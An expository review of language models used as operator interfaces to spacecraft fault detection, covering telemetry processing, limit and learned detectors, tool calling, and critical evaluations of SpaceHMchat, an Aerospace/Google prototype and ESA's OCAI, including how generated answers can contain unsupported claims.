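# Language models as operator interfaces to spacecraft fault detection: tool calling, grounding in telemetry and unsupported answers

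## How spacecraft faults are detected and how a language model calls tools

A spacecraft operator monitors a spacecraft from the ground and is responsible for the commands sent to it. Operators work from telemetry, which consists of the voltages, temperatures, switch states and other values that the spacecraft sends down by radio. A spacecraft can have thousands of telemetry channels, so operators rely on software that watches them and raises an alarm when one looks wrong. Engineers have recently begun to put a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, between the operator and that software. The operator types a question in ordinary language, and the model requests data from other programs and writes an answer from the results.

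Engineers disagree about how much of fault detection to give to a language model. Some designs use the model only to run existing detectors. Others have it explain alarms using mission documents, read the telemetry directly, or propose and even send commands. Most of these systems are prototypes tested on simulated or laboratory data. Judging them takes some knowledge of how conventional software detects faults and what a language model does when it calls a tool.

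### One voltage, from the battery to the screen

To measure a quantity such as battery voltage, an onboard sensor produces a small electrical signal, and a converter turns that signal into a whole number, or count. These counts can be quite coarse. *Calibration of Analog Housekeeping Data* (Gold, 1985) describes an 8-bit converter on the solar probe Ulysses that covered 0 to 5.10 V, so one count was worth 0.020 V at the converter. The voltage of one line, a 10-volt reference, was multiplied by 0.318 before it reached the converter, so each count represented about 0.063 V on the line itself. A count of 160 meant roughly 10.06 V and a count of 161 roughly 10.13 V, and no value in between could appear in the data received on the ground.

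The spacecraft packs the count into a packet with other values and transmits it. On the ground, a mission control system unpacks it. Yamcs' *TM Packet Processing*, part of the documentation for an open-source system of this kind, gives the order of events. The software stamps the packet with a generation time, looks up in a mission database where each value sits, and extracts the raw count. It then applies a calibration rule to turn the count into volts. SCOS-2000, the European Space Agency's control software, can do this with a polynomial, which ESA's *SCOS-2000 Database Import ICD* (2009) writes as

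Y = A0 + A1·X + A2·X² + A3·X³ + A4·X⁴

where X is the raw count and Y the value in engineering units. For the Ulysses line only A1 would differ from zero, at 0.062893. A wrong coefficient in the database yields a wrong voltage that looks perfectly ordinary, and every program further along inherits it.

Yamcs next checks whether the value is within its validity range. If it isn't, which usually means that something went wrong in transmission, Yamcs marks the value invalid, skips the limit check and raises no alarm. The absence of an alarm can therefore mean that the battery is fine or that the check never ran. The value's status distinguishes the two cases. Yamcs' *get parameter value* lists four statuses: acquired, not received, invalid and expired. A value is expired when its packet should have been updated by now but has not been.

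Finally, the voltage appears on the operator's display under a name such as BatteryVoltage1, and Yamcs can mark the warning and alarm limits there.

### Fixed limits and FDIR

A fault is a defect in the spacecraft, while an anomaly is telemetry that departs from what is expected, whether or not a fault caused it. For example, a drop in battery voltage may come from a failed cell or from a heater that was switched on deliberately. Fault detection, isolation and recovery (FDIR) is the work of noticing a fault, finding where it is and restoring safe operation. *Towards the standardization of FDIR in Europe* (Rosa, Radu and Girouart, 2024) describes FDIR as fault management with a focus on active mitigation, so an alarm has to lead to some action.

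Conventional FDIR relies on predefined thresholds, confirmation times and operator supervision, according to *On-board Telemetry Monitoring in Autonomous Satellites* (2026). A confirmation time is how long a violation must last before the software acts on it. *Space AI* (2025) describes the usual recovery sequence, in which the system isolates the suspect component, switches to a known safe mode, and keeps essential functions running until people on the ground can verify what happened. The same survey recommends that on-board systems handle frequent, well-understood anomalies and pass the ambiguous ones to operators. If missions work that way, operators and any language model helping them will tend to get the harder questions.

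The program that finds the problem is called a detector. The simplest detectors compare a value with a fixed range. The European standard for on-board monitoring, ECSS's *Telemetry and telecommand packet utilization* (2016), requires this limit check and an expected-value check for things like switch states. It also includes an optional check on how much a value changes between consecutive readings. A parameter can have separate warning and danger limits. Each check also has a repetition number, which is the number of consecutive consistent results needed before its status changes. This stops one noisy sample from raising an event.

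Ground software works in much the same way. Yamcs' *Alarms Sheet* defines five levels of alarm, from watch to severe, and lets engineers set different limits for different operating states. It also lets them require several violations in a row before the software generates an alarm event, although the value counts as out of limits from the first violation. A query for alarm events and a query for the current limit status can therefore give different answers about the same battery at the same moment.

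Limit checks remain popular because they need little computation, apply to almost anything and are easy to understand, but they miss anomalies that stay within the limits. For example, a battery's voltage should fall while the spacecraft passes through the Earth's shadow, but a limit check won't flag a voltage that holds steady within its limits. Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues (2024) report in *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry* that operators usually find the more sophisticated anomalies by hand, and that this is expensive and error-prone.

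### Detectors that predict

The main alternative is to learn what normal telemetry looks like, predict the next value, and flag large misses. Hundman, Constantinou and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Spacecraft Anomalies Using LSTMs and Nonparametric Dynamic Thresholding*, did this at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory with a type of neural network suited to sequences. They trained one small network per channel, on past values of that channel and on coded information about commands. The error at each step, known as the residual, is

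e = |measured − predicted|

and the detector flags a reading when its residual exceeds

threshold = mean + z × standard deviation

with the mean and standard deviation taken over recent residuals. Suppose the predictions for a battery voltage miss by 0.02 V on average, with a standard deviation of 0.01 V, and an engineer sets z to 3. The threshold is 0.02 + 3 × 0.01 = 0.05 V. If the network predicts 28.10 V and the battery reads 28.14 V, the residual is 0.04 V and nothing happens. At 28.16 V the residual is 0.06 V and the detector flags it. The threshold has to come from the channel's own history. On the Ulysses line, where readings move in steps of 0.063 V, a threshold of 0.05 V could flag ordinary flicker between neighbouring counts.

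A fixed z of 3 is a simplification. If residuals followed a bell curve, a little over 0.1% of healthy readings would still exceed the threshold. Hundman and colleagues were processing more than a million values a day, so a healthy spacecraft would produce over a thousand flagged readings daily. A statistical test also rejected the bell-curve assumption for every channel they examined. Their method therefore smooths the residuals first and then tries many values of z, from 2.5 to 10 in the experiments. It picks the threshold that removes the most spread from the residuals while flagging the fewest readings and stretches. A further step, called pruning, reclassifies flagged stretches as normal if their peaks do not stand out clearly from the noise below.

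Whether any of this works well depends on two numbers. A false alarm is a flag with no real anomaly behind it. Precision is the share of flags that are real, and recall is the share of real anomalies that the detector flags:

precision = true alarms / (true alarms + false alarms)

recall = true alarms / (true alarms + missed anomalies)

Hundman and colleagues tested their anomaly detector on real telemetry containing 105 labelled anomalies from the SMAP satellite and the Mars rover Curiosity. Without pruning, precision was 48.9% and recall 84.8%, or 89 anomalies found and 93 false alarms. With pruning, precision rose to 87.5% and recall fell to 80.0%, or 84 anomalies found and 12 false alarms. Pruning removed 81 false alarms and lost five detections, which looks like a good trade.

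The system seemed less effective in daily use than in the test. The test used only channels and periods that contained an anomaly, so it left out most of the quiet telemetry in which false alarms accumulate, and the researchers called the precision figures overly optimistic. In a pilot with SMAP's operators, covering more than 700 channels, the system caught several confirmed anomalies. False alarms were still a major obstacle to adoption, because investigating even a couple of them can discourage operators from using the system.

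The trade-off can also be much harsher. Kotowski and colleagues ran an adapted version of the same detector on six channels of a real ESA mission. Without pruning, it had a recall of 0.894 and a precision of 0.148, so most of its alarms were false. Pruning raised precision to 0.999 but cut recall to 0.424, so the detector missed more than half the events.

Faults are hard to detect partly because strange telemetry is often intentional. In a second ESA mission in the benchmark, experts labelled 644 events, of which 613 were what Kotowski and colleagues call rare nominal events, such as planned manoeuvres and calibrations, and only 31 were anomalies. A reset, for example, is routine if an operator commanded it and an anomaly otherwise. The voltage trace alone may not be enough to tell which, so somebody has to check the command log or the mission plan. A language model with access to several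 sources seems attractive for this sort of cross-checking.

### What happens in a tool call

On its own, a language model takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a telemetry archive or run a detector. Tool calling gets round this with an agreed format. Developers describe each available tool in the prompt, the text the model receives before it writes anything. The description gives the tool's name and purpose and lists its arguments, each with a type such as number or date. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of such designs, calls these descriptions tool schemas.

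For example, a mission might have two tools, one that lists alarms and one that runs a learned detector. An operator asks whether battery 1 has behaved oddly since 06:00. The model first writes a structured request as text, such as `run_detector(parameter="BatteryVoltage1", start="06:00", end="09:00")`. A separate, conventional program reads the request, checks that the arguments fit the schema, runs the detector and adds the result to the model's input. The result is one flagged stretch from 07:42 to 07:45, with a largest residual of 0.06 V against a threshold of 0.05 V. The model then answers that the voltage departed from its predicted value for three minutes from 07:42, by up to 0.06 V.

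Every number in that answer came from the detector, and the operator can confirm this by checking the request and the result. This is the main reason to build interfaces this way. Xu argues that tools and retrieved documents make a system more reliable by tying claims to evidence and letting people inspect the intermediate steps. The schema check also helps by rejecting requests with errors such as a missing end time, but it won't catch a well-formed request for the wrong battery.

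Tool calling can keep the model's answer close to what the detector returned, but it does not improve the detector's precision. When the detector raises a false alarm, a model that reports the result accurately passes that false alarm on to the operator.

One tool call often isn't enough, so a language model can be run as an agent, in a loop where it chooses tool calls, reads their results and decides what to do next. The standard pattern is ReAct, short for reasoning and acting. The model writes a short piece of reasoning, makes a tool call (the action), receives the result (the observation) and repeats. In the battery example, the model might reason that a command could have caused the brief dip, search the command log from 07:30 to 07:45 and find that a heater came on at 07:41. It can then answer that the dip began a minute after the heater command, which is more useful to the operator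 than the flag alone.

Xu describes one turn of the loop more formally. At step t, the agent receives an observation o_t and retrieves relevant memory m_t. The model, treated as a policy π, proposes an action given both: a_t ~ π(· | o_t, m_t). A validator checks the proposal, other software executes it, and the outcome updates the memory and the environment for step t + 1. The "~" means the action is sampled, so the same question can lead to different tool calls. Xu also warns that small errors compound over long sequences. For example, if the first search covers the wrong hour, every later step relies on the wrong data.

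*Developing AI Agents for Satellite Operations* (Li, 2025) describes a ReAct design for a satellite ground system. Li believes a language model cannot reason directly over raw telemetry, so machine learning software first models the channels and passes the agent a summary of what changed. Log messages are already text and can go to the model unchanged. For operators' questions, Li proposes a chatbot in which one model routes each query either to a model that calls tools or to one that answers questions about the hardware and software.

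The question-answering model depends on retrieval, also called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Manuals and procedures for a particular satellite are usually proprietary, so a general language model has not seen them in training. Retrieval software splits these documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts each question in the same way, finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's, and adds them to the prompt. Li expects this to reduce hallucinations, which are plausible but unsupported statements. Retrieval can only help if it finds the right passage, and a manual for an older software version may match the question as closely as the current one.

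### Where an error can enter

Even the single battery query could go wrong at several points. The model may choose the wrong tool. If it had listed alarm events instead of running the detector, it would probably have found none, because a residual of 0.06 V is far from a fixed limit. It may choose the right tool but give it the wrong arguments, such as battery 2, or 06:00 local time when the archive uses universal time. The call may then fail because the archive is down or the request times out.

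A tool call can run without an error and still return a bad result. For example, the latest voltage reading might be an hour old and have the status "expired", but if the tool's developers passed on only the number, the model gets no sign that the reading is out of date. Failures that produce no error message are the hardest for an operator to deal with.

The last place an unsupported claim can enter is the wording of the answer. Suppose the detector returns no flags and the model writes that battery 1 is healthy. That result shows only that no residual passed 0.05 V between 06:00 and 09:00. The model added "healthy" without support, and a busy operator would read it just like the rest of the sentence. Researchers try to measure such claims by checking answers against tool results.

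## The language model as an interface to existing detectors

In the most cautious design, existing detectors find the anomalies, and the language model only turns an operator's question into tool calls and the results into sentences, as in the first battery query.

### Why keep the model's job small

With this design, engineers can test the detector and the language model separately. *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection* (2026), for example, benchmarks a range of detectors on ESA telemetry, and engineers can do the same with their own mission's data. The precision and recall they measure for a detector still hold after they add a chat window or switch language models. If the language model read the telemetry itself, they would have to test again with every new version of the model.

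Mistakes also become easier to find. An engineer who doubts an answer can check the request and the result, and can rerun the detector with the same data and settings, which should produce the same flags. If a model is instead given 2,000 voltage readings and writes that they seem unusual, the engineer has no intermediate result to check.

A language model interface would give operators easier access to learned detectors. *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection* reports that many monitoring systems still rely on threshold alarms. Part of the reason may be that somebody has to write code to configure and run anything more elaborate. Li also expects a chatbot to give operators the same natural-language interface on every mission, whatever the ground software, so they can move between missions more easily.

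*Satellite Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI for low-orbit constellations, takes a similar position on calculations such as orbit prediction and collision assessment, where the results must obey physical laws. It recommends that the language model interpret the request, call specialised solvers and combine their numerical results. But the survey describes standard tool calling as unreliable, because the software accepts the model's proposals without checking them against physical constraints. Its remedy includes giving each solver a strict description of the inputs it accepts and the conditions under which its results hold. The software could then, for instance, reject a request to run a detector on telemetry from an eclipse if the detector was trained only on telemetry from sunlit periods.

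### Li's case for translating telemetry first

Li makes the fullest argument for putting conventional machine learning between the telemetry and the language model. A satellite produces thousands to tens of thousands of time series, and operators need answers in close to real time. Li describes a program called AIMS (Advanced Intelligent Monitoring System) that fits a prediction to each series and measures how widely the readings scatter around it:

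σ = √( (1/N) × Σ (measured − predicted)² )

where N is the number of readings. AIMS looks for readings that depart from the predicted pattern and for increases in σ, which may mean that the channel has become noisier or that the prediction no longer fits. The agent receives a summary of these changes instead of the series.

The harder problem is deciding which changes matter. Li (2025), in *Digital Twins and AI Agents for Space Missions*, points out that normal behaviour depends on what the satellite is doing. Firing a thruster heats it up, and an eclipse drains the battery. A detector trained only on quiet periods will flag both. Li's software therefore learns a separate prediction for each state and switches between them:

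prediction = (1 − q) × quiet prediction + q × event prediction

where q is 1 during the event and 0 otherwise. Suppose the quiet prediction for a thruster is 20 °C and the prediction during a manoeuvre is 60 °C. A reading of 58 °C is alarming when q is 0 and unremarkable when q is 1. Setting q correctly takes some care. A manoeuvre may use only some of the thrusters, so the software has to check that a manoeuvre is under way and that this particular thruster is enabled before it expects a temperature spike.

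Li's software then tries to match each event to a trigger, such as a command or an eclipse, and treats an event without a known trigger as a potential anomaly. In the battery example, it would ideally link the dip at 07:42 to the heater command before the language model received anything. The agent described earlier found that link only because it searched the command log. Li's design doesn't depend on the model running that search, which seems to be an advantage, but the agent cannot detect anything that AIMS leaves out of the summary.

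The evidence for the design is thin. Li reported in May 2025 that the modelling and monitoring software was in operation but the language-model agent was still in development. Neither of Li's papers tests the agent or checks the premise by giving a model raw telemetry. *PHOENIX* (2026), which describes a different satellite system, gives the premise some second-hand support by citing a benchmark in which off-the-shelf language models handled single channels but failed on several at once. But the premise is probably too strong as stated, because another system, SpaceHMchat, puts sensor readings directly into the prompt for two of its four tasks, with good reported scores on both.

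### SpaceHMchat and its laboratory satellite

In January 2026, engineers at China's National Key Lab of Aerospace Power System and Plasma Technology released SpaceHMchat, an open-source assistant for people who look after spacecraft power systems. These systems fail often, and the operator of a large constellation may have thousands of them to watch. SpaceHMchat runs on Qwen3, a family of language models that users can download and run on their own computers. Li also requires a model that runs locally, because missions cannot send satellite data to a model over the open internet.

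The engineers tested SpaceHMchat on a laboratory power system, which Xi'an Jiaotong University's *XJTU Spacecraft Power System (XJTU-SPS)* describes in detail. A simulator replaces the solar panels. It supplies power to batteries, regulators and three simulated loads, reproducing the cycle of sunlight and shadow of a 95-minute orbit. The 33 sensors record quantities such as voltage, current and temperature.

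The resulting dataset has four parts. One contains fault-free runs of up to 94 orbits for training software to forecast telemetry, and another contains fault-free runs for training it to recognise what the power system is doing. A third, for anomaly detection, has more than 700,000 time steps. The last contains recordings of 17 types of fault, including deteriorating solar cells, an open circuit in a battery and an insulation breakdown on the bus, the line that carries power around the spacecraft.

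The rig has five battery packs, but the sensors cover only packs 2, 3 and 4. The engineers also left out short circuits in the batteries and loads, which they considered too dangerous to create. According to Xi'an Jiaotong University, a sudden short circuit trips the protection circuits immediately and then looks like an open circuit, so the dataset treats the two as one class. A program trained on these data could not distinguish the two, which could matter a great deal to an operator deciding whether to reconnect a battery.

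### Four jobs and the technique for each

SpaceHMchat first identifies the working condition, meaning what the power system is doing at the time. The prompt contains a decision tree in words, and the model follows it step by step. A solar panel voltage above 1 V means the spacecraft is in sunlight, and a load drawing more than 0.5 A means a task is running. Later steps compare load power with panel power and use battery readings to distinguish kinds of charging. The final step compares every sensor with its normal range. In one example, the panels were at 28.746 V, the loads drew nothing, and the batteries were taking in about 0.4 A each while their voltage barely rose. The model classified this as constant-voltage charging in sunlight with no task running.

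The model does all this by reading numbers in its prompt. An ordinary program could follow the same tree and would not need testing for reasoning errors, so the language model seems to add little here beyond the wording of the answer.

Anomaly detection is the job in which SpaceHMchat's language model acts as an interface to detectors. The model uses tool calls to list, configure, train and run detectors from a library. It makes these calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting language models to other software.

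For fault localisation, which means naming the type of fault, the engineers fine-tuned (further trained) Qwen3-14B, a fairly small language model, on questions and answers made from the fault recordings. Each question contains sensor readings, statistics such as the mean of each channel, and a list of possible faults. The engineers used LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The language model classifies the fault itself, without a separate detector.

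For maintenance decisions, SpaceHMchat searches a knowledge base of old failure reports, design documents and expert consultations. The design also allows web searches. The model then lists possible causes, rates the severity of the fault, suggests repairs and cites the documents it retrieved.

### Training and running a detector by conversation

The developers published a complete dialogue in which a user sets up a detector. When the user asks which algorithms are available, the model lists those in the library and gives some advice on choosing between them. One entry is "Nothing", which the dialogue later shows is the setting for leaving out a component.

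The user picks MTGNN, a neural network that learns which sensors depend on one another and predicts their next values. The language model returns 43 parameters with their defaults, including an anomaly threshold of 0.5. The user changes one, the number of samples processed at a time during training, to 2048. They then type the location of the training file and tell the language model to begin. Training starts late in the evening, and the next morning the language model returns a message that it has finished.

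Finally, the user gives the location of a test file. The model runs the detector and returns a list of flagged stretches that begins at 18:51:44, with a chart and a file containing the full list. The user asks what the spacecraft was doing just before one of these stretches, and the model works through the decision tree to answer.

This looks convenient, since the user wrote no code and could follow each step. But some of what the model wrote did not come from a tool. After reporting the flagged stretches, the model suggested trying Isolation Forest or LSTM-AE if the results were disappointing, though neither was in the list of available algorithms. The harm is small, because an operator who asked for one would soon find out that it was unavailable. In a report on a real battery, an addition like this could be harder to spot.

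The user also gave the algorithm, the parameter and its new value, and the location of each file, so the model mostly had to copy these into its requests. If an operator asks whether battery 1 has behaved oddly since 06:00, the model has to work out which detector, channel and time range to use. This is harder, and it is the task that would justify using a language model.

### What the scores count

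The developers ran 50 randomly chosen tasks through SpaceHMchat and tested fault localisation separately on a much larger set of samples. All the data came from the laboratory rig.

| Job | Result | What the result counts |
|---|---|---|
| Working condition | 50 of 50 | Conclusions that match the true condition |
| Anomaly detection | 49 of 50 | Tasks completed at the first attempt |
| Anomaly detection | 250 of 251 | Requests that follow the tool-calling syntax |
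| Fault localisation | 89.43% of over 85,000 | Samples given the right fault type |
| Maintenance decisions | 50 of 50 | Answers judged helpful |
| Maintenance decisions | 939 of 965 | Citations that lead to an existing document |

The developers' "tool invocation accuracy" of 250 out of 251 measures only whether each request was well formed, so a request for the wrong battery or the wrong hour still counts as accurate. The 50 tasks produced about five requests each, which suggests that they followed much the same script as the published dialogue, where the user lists the algorithms, asks for parameters, changes one, trains the detector and runs it. Of the 50 tasks, 49 ran to the end on the first try, and the other succeeded on the second. Fifty tasks are too few to reveal much about rare failures.

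None of these figures measures the quality of the detector. The developers left it unscored because it depends on the algorithm the user picks, which is reasonable if the aim is to test only the interface. But their own examples show how much detector quality matters. In a shorter dialogue, a user ran MTGNN on the same test file with different settings and a threshold of 0.0156, and the first stretch it flagged ran from 18:43:23 to 18:44:15. In the complete dialogue, with the threshold at 0.5, the detector flagged nothing before 18:51:44. At least one run must be wrong about the earlier stretch, through either a false alarm or a miss, yet both runs would count as completed tasks.

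When a user asked for the working condition, SpaceHMchat gave yet another account of that stretch, answering that the batteries were charging at constant voltage and that every sensor had passed inspection. An operator who asked both questions could therefore be told that the same 52 seconds were both anomalous and normal. Both answers might faithfully report the results of their checks, since a range check and a learned detector look for different things, but the operator would need to know which check each answer came from.

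The perfect score for working conditions is less impressive than it looks. The developers also report that all 350 reasoning steps were correct, seven for each task. But no path through the decision tree uses more than five of its seven steps, so at least 100 of the 350 seem to be steps that the model only had to skip. The model did reach the same conclusion all ten times when the developers repeated one sample, which is reassuring because a program that samples its output can give different answers to the same input.

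The fault localisation test was by far the largest, and the model named the wrong fault in about 9,000 of the samples. It chose from a list of faults that were already in its training data, so the score is little evidence of how it would handle a new one. The developers report that Qwen3-14B did poorly without fine-tuning. They give no score for a conventional classifier trained on the same recordings, which is the comparison an engineer would want before using a language model for the task.

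The score also does not cover the model's explanation, which can be wrong even when the fault type is right. In the published dialogue, the spacecraft was in shadow and battery pack 2 supplied no current, while packs 3 and 4 supplied 0.34 A and 0.35 A. The model's diagnosis of an open circuit in pack 2 seems sensible, but its later statement that only packs 3 and 4 were supplying the load had no basis in the telemetry, because packs 1 and 5 have no sensors. The model's output also gave a bus voltage of 16.4 V and a power of 16.8 W. Packs 3 and 4 would provide only about 11 W at that voltage, so packs 1 and 5 were presumably still working.

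### Citations that lead nowhere

The maintenance answers contained 965 citations, about 19 per answer. Of these citations, 26 could not be traced, or roughly one for every two answers. The developers say that the model dropped some references while generating text, but that the contents exist in the knowledge base and no errors or hallucinations were involved.

This may be true, but they don't describe how they matched statements to documents once the references were lost. In a note under their results, they are more guarded, attributing the missing references "mainly" to this loss and denying only that the content has serious errors. In any case, an operator in the middle of a fault has to act on the answer as it appears on the screen, and cannot check a claim until someone finds the matching passage in the knowledge base.

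The developers checked that the document behind each of the 939 traceable citations exists, but a real document may not support the sentence that cites it. The published answer about battery pack 2 included a warning that some loads might lose power and gave KazSat-1 as a similar case. According to the model's output, KazSat-1 lost contact because its processor failed. The cited document may describe that failure accurately, but it is poor evidence about what happens when a battery drops out.

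The same answer makes a worse mistake by identifying the wrong packs as faulty. The user had written that pack 2 had failed and that the other four appeared to be working, but in the Chinese original the model recommends pausing the overcharging of "faulty" packs 3 and 4. The developers' English translation leaves out the numbers, so a reader of the English would not notice the error. An experienced engineer would probably catch it, but the developers want junior assistants to handle the common faults with SpaceHMchat's help. They judged all 50 maintenance answers in the test helpful, but an answer can be helpful overall and still contain an error like this.

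This part of the system looks strongest on speed. SpaceHMchat took a little over two minutes for each part of a maintenance answer, and the developers estimate that an expert would need more than 30 minutes to find and analyse the same information by hand. They did not time any experts, but a large saving seems plausible, even though checking the citations would take up some of the time saved.

### The comparison with an unaided model

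The developers also put their questions to the underlying Qwen3 models without the added techniques. When asked for the available detectors, the unaided model replied that it could not see the user's files and offered general advice. This answer was honest, but the comparison doesn't show that conversation is better than a menu or a short script. To test that, the developers would have needed operators to run the same detectors with each interface.

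The comparison on working conditions is more revealing. Asked about the period from 18:43:23 to 18:44:15, the unaided model answered that all major subsystems were nominal and gave a panel voltage of 29.42 V, a current of about 1.01 A and a power of 29.7 to 29.8 W. These figures may be invented, especially as SpaceHMchat gave 28.746 V for the same period.

However, the figures are consistent with one another, since 29.42 × 1.01 is about 29.7. In the fault localisation comparison, the unaided model's reasoning refers to data the user had provided, so it may have had telemetry here too. The complete dialogues the developers published cover only SpaceHMchat, so they do not show whether the numbers are real readings or plausible inventions.

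The unaided model reported no degradation in attitude control, communications or computing, but no telemetry from the laboratory rig could support that statement, because the rig contains only a power system. SpaceHMchat made no such claim, probably because its prompt prescribes the form of the answer as well as the steps. A fixed form is a simple safeguard against unsupported claims, and it would work just as well for reporting a detector's output. The model would fill in the detector's name, the channel, the period, the largest residual and the threshold, and the form would have no field for declaring the spacecraft healthy.

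### The Aerospace Corporation and Google's prototype

In April 2026, the Aerospace Corporation, an American organisation that gives technical advice on space programmes, announced a related tool with Google's public sector division. Its announcement, *Aerospace and Google Public Sector Collaborate to Modernize Satellite Anomaly Resolution* (2026), describes a proof of concept for engineers on call for large constellations. These engineers often have to switch between separate screens for a satellite's telemetry, its payload and the ground network. When an alarm goes off, they can spend critical minutes comparing the three by hand to decide whether the threat is real.

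The tool is supposed to monitor every satellite, flag unusual behaviour and gather the relevant information in one place. In the announcement's example, a momentum wheel (a spinning wheel that helps control where a satellite points) oscillates only when a particular payload is switched on. A fixed limit could easily miss this, because only the combination is unusual. The tool would connect the oscillation with recent payload activity or space weather and suggest possible causes.

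These are aims, and the announcement contains no test results, so readers cannot tell how many anomalies the tool catches, how many false alarms it raises or whether it saves time. It also does not describe how the tool divides the work between detectors and a language model. Google's representative looked forward to seeing the tool move "from a concept into operational use", which implies that it was not yet in operational use.

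Other descriptions of the tool are easier to misread. The Aerospace Corporation's *Aerospace and Google prototype AI-assisted monitoring of satellite constellations* (2026) calls it a prototype but describes its functions in the present tense, as though it were already monitoring satellites. The corporation's headline *Aerospace Corp., Google Public Sector Deploy AI Tool* (2026), posted nine days after the announcement, says the two organisations are deploying a tool to cut response times. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Aerospace and Google collaborate on AI for satellite operations* is closer to the original because it calls the tool an early demonstration. It adds that operators remain responsible for evaluating the tool's recommendations.

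Those recommendations would also take the tool beyond reporting what a detector found. If a wheel oscillates whenever a payload is on, the payload might be causing the oscillation, or the satellite might turn in a particular way each time it uses the payload, and that turning might disturb the wheel. A detector can establish that the oscillation and the payload use happen together. To choose between the explanations, an engineer needs to know how the satellite was built and is operated, and most of that knowledge is in documents.

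## The language model as an explainer of alarms from mission documents

When a detector flags battery 1 at 07:42, the operator gets a time, a channel and a number. They still have to work out what happened, and much of the information they need is in manuals, procedures and reports on earlier anomalies. Some engineers want a language model to help. Retrieval software searches the mission's documents, and the model writes an explanation of the alarm that cites the passages it used.

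### Why operators want help with documents

The strongest argument for using a language model to explain alarms from mission documents is how much there is to read. Schefels, Hartmann and colleagues report in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Space Operations* that the flight control team for Columbus, the European laboratory on the International Space Station, has nearly 400,000 documents. The longest manual in their study had 8,700 pages. Some emergencies on Columbus require a specific response very quickly, so flight controllers memorise the most critical material and have to look up the rest.

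Searching also slows less urgent work. *A Scalable Architecture for Integrating AI and Non-AI Agents* (Feiteirinha, Vicente and Palladino, 2025) reports that engineers at EUMETSAT, which runs Europe's weather satellites, frequently spend hours or days reproducing anomalies, searching scattered documents or checking procedures. These engineers maintain the mission control software, so an operator dealing with an alarm may lose less time.

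*Innovating Space Operations with AI* (Policella, Martinez and colleagues, 2025) describes how engineers at ESA's ground stations investigate incidents through emails, chats and several unconnected databases. No official record shows whether a similar incident has happened before, so senior staff often repeat difficult investigations by hand. Policella and colleagues also regard first-time anomalies on spacecraft as the exception. If they are right, most alarms probably already have a written explanation, and the difficulty is finding it.

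A cited answer is also fairly quick to check. If the model writes that switching on a heater lowers the battery voltage and links to a page of the power manual, the operator can read that page. Engineers can correct the assistant by replacing an old procedure in the document store, without retraining the model, but they have to keep the store current. Vicente, Silva and colleagues (2025), who built EUMETSAT's document assistant Mofie, warn in *Maintenance lifecycle of mission control applications* that documentation for long-lived systems frequently becomes outdated or fragmented.

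### How OCAI searches

ESA's tool for this problem is OCAI, the Operations CompAnIon. In 2021, more than 70 specialists at ESOC, the agency's operations centre in Darmstadt, drew up a plan for AI in mission operations that identified 14 uses. ESA's *A²I Roadmap* summarises the plan, and its *Leveraging AI and Automation to Achieve Innovation in Operations* (2022) lists OCAI as one of two prototypes for validating it.

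*Bridging ESA Innovations with Commercial Space Operations* (Madhogaria, Nidugala and colleagues, 2025) explains how OCAI works. It collects procedures, manuals, anomaly reports, logs and data from the telemetry and command archives, then builds a knowledge graph, which is a database of things and the relationships between them. An ontology defines which kinds of thing the graph can contain, such as commands, telemetry parameters and procedures. For example, the graph could link the parameter BatteryVoltage1 to the packet that carries it and to the procedure for a low battery.

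OCAI can search the documents by keyword or by meaning. Keyword search uses the BM25 formula, which ranks a document higher if the query's words appear in it often. It gives rare words more weight, so "BatteryVoltage1" counts for much more than "voltage". Keyword search is fast and works well for exact names and document numbers.

To search by meaning, OCAI compares embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. It measures how close two embeddings a and b are with

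cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. If a question has the embedding (3, 4) and a passage has (4, 3), their similarity is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A passage with the embedding (4, −3) has a similarity of 0. Searching by similarity can find a passage about "loss of charge" when the operator typed "battery draining". But it can also return a passage about battery 2 to someone who asked about battery 1, because the two passages mean nearly the same thing. OCAI can search for keywords first and then reorder the results by similarity.

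OCAI also connects the documents to live data. If a query matches an entry in the knowledge graph, OCAI looks up the predefined calls to mission systems linked to that entry. A search that matches BatteryVoltage1 can bring up the parameter's telemetry along with the manual. OCAI gives each call the relevance score of its entry, so the most relevant data appear first. No language model has to choose the tool or write the arguments, which removes some of the errors tool calling can introduce.

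### Which ESA tools write answers

By May 2025, 14 missions at ESOC were using OCAI to find information and train new flight controllers. De Canio, Ntagiou and colleagues (2025) report in *Artificial Intelligence for mission operations automation roadmap* that more than half of ESOC's missions had adopted it. These figures are for the search tool. According to Madhogaria and colleagues, developers were still adding other features, including answers written by a large language model, automatic reports and summaries of search results.

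ESA's undated web pages fit this history. On the page that seems older, ESA counts six missions and notes that OCAI could not yet answer questions. On the *A²I Roadmap* page, it counts ten and lists content generation among upcoming developments. OCAI's popularity is good evidence that operators want better search, but it hardly shows that generated explanations work.

It is unclear whether OCAI's generated answers have since gone into regular use. Telespazio Germany planned to add OCAI to EASE-Rise, its commercial mission control system, and to try it on a small constellation of thermal-imaging satellites. Madhogaria and colleagues' paper describes this integration as complete in its introduction but as work in progress in its status section. In May 2026, Telespazio Germany (2026) announced that EASE-Rise now fully included a different AI product, AIKO's gifted_GENE.

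ESA's root-cause anomaly assistant, which uses a language model, gathers and consolidates information that flight control teams used to collect by hand. According to ESA, developers had made it operational on two missions and were refining plans to extend it to others. The agency's description contains no accuracy figures.

### The German experiments

The German Space Operations Center published more detail about what went wrong. In August 2023, Schefels and colleagues tried several small language models with retrieval. Mission documents are confidential and the centre had no private cloud, so everything had to run on office laptops. The models, including one based on Llama 2, are now very old.

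The researchers first asked the model for a summary of the anomaly detection methods described in a set of papers. Many answers covered only a few of the methods, and sometimes only one. Some descriptions contained errors that only a reader who already knew the subject could detect. The model did better on specific questions about a software manual and often named the correct procedure. Retrieving between four and eight passages gave adequate results. With only one passage, the model could not combine documents, while too many brought in irrelevant material.

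Another test used the centre's internal wiki, which mixes German with English and full sentences with notes, and contains uncommon abbreviations. Adjusting the settings that control how the model picks its words made the answers more accurate, but the model still invented a significant share of its claims and gave different answers when the researchers repeated a question.

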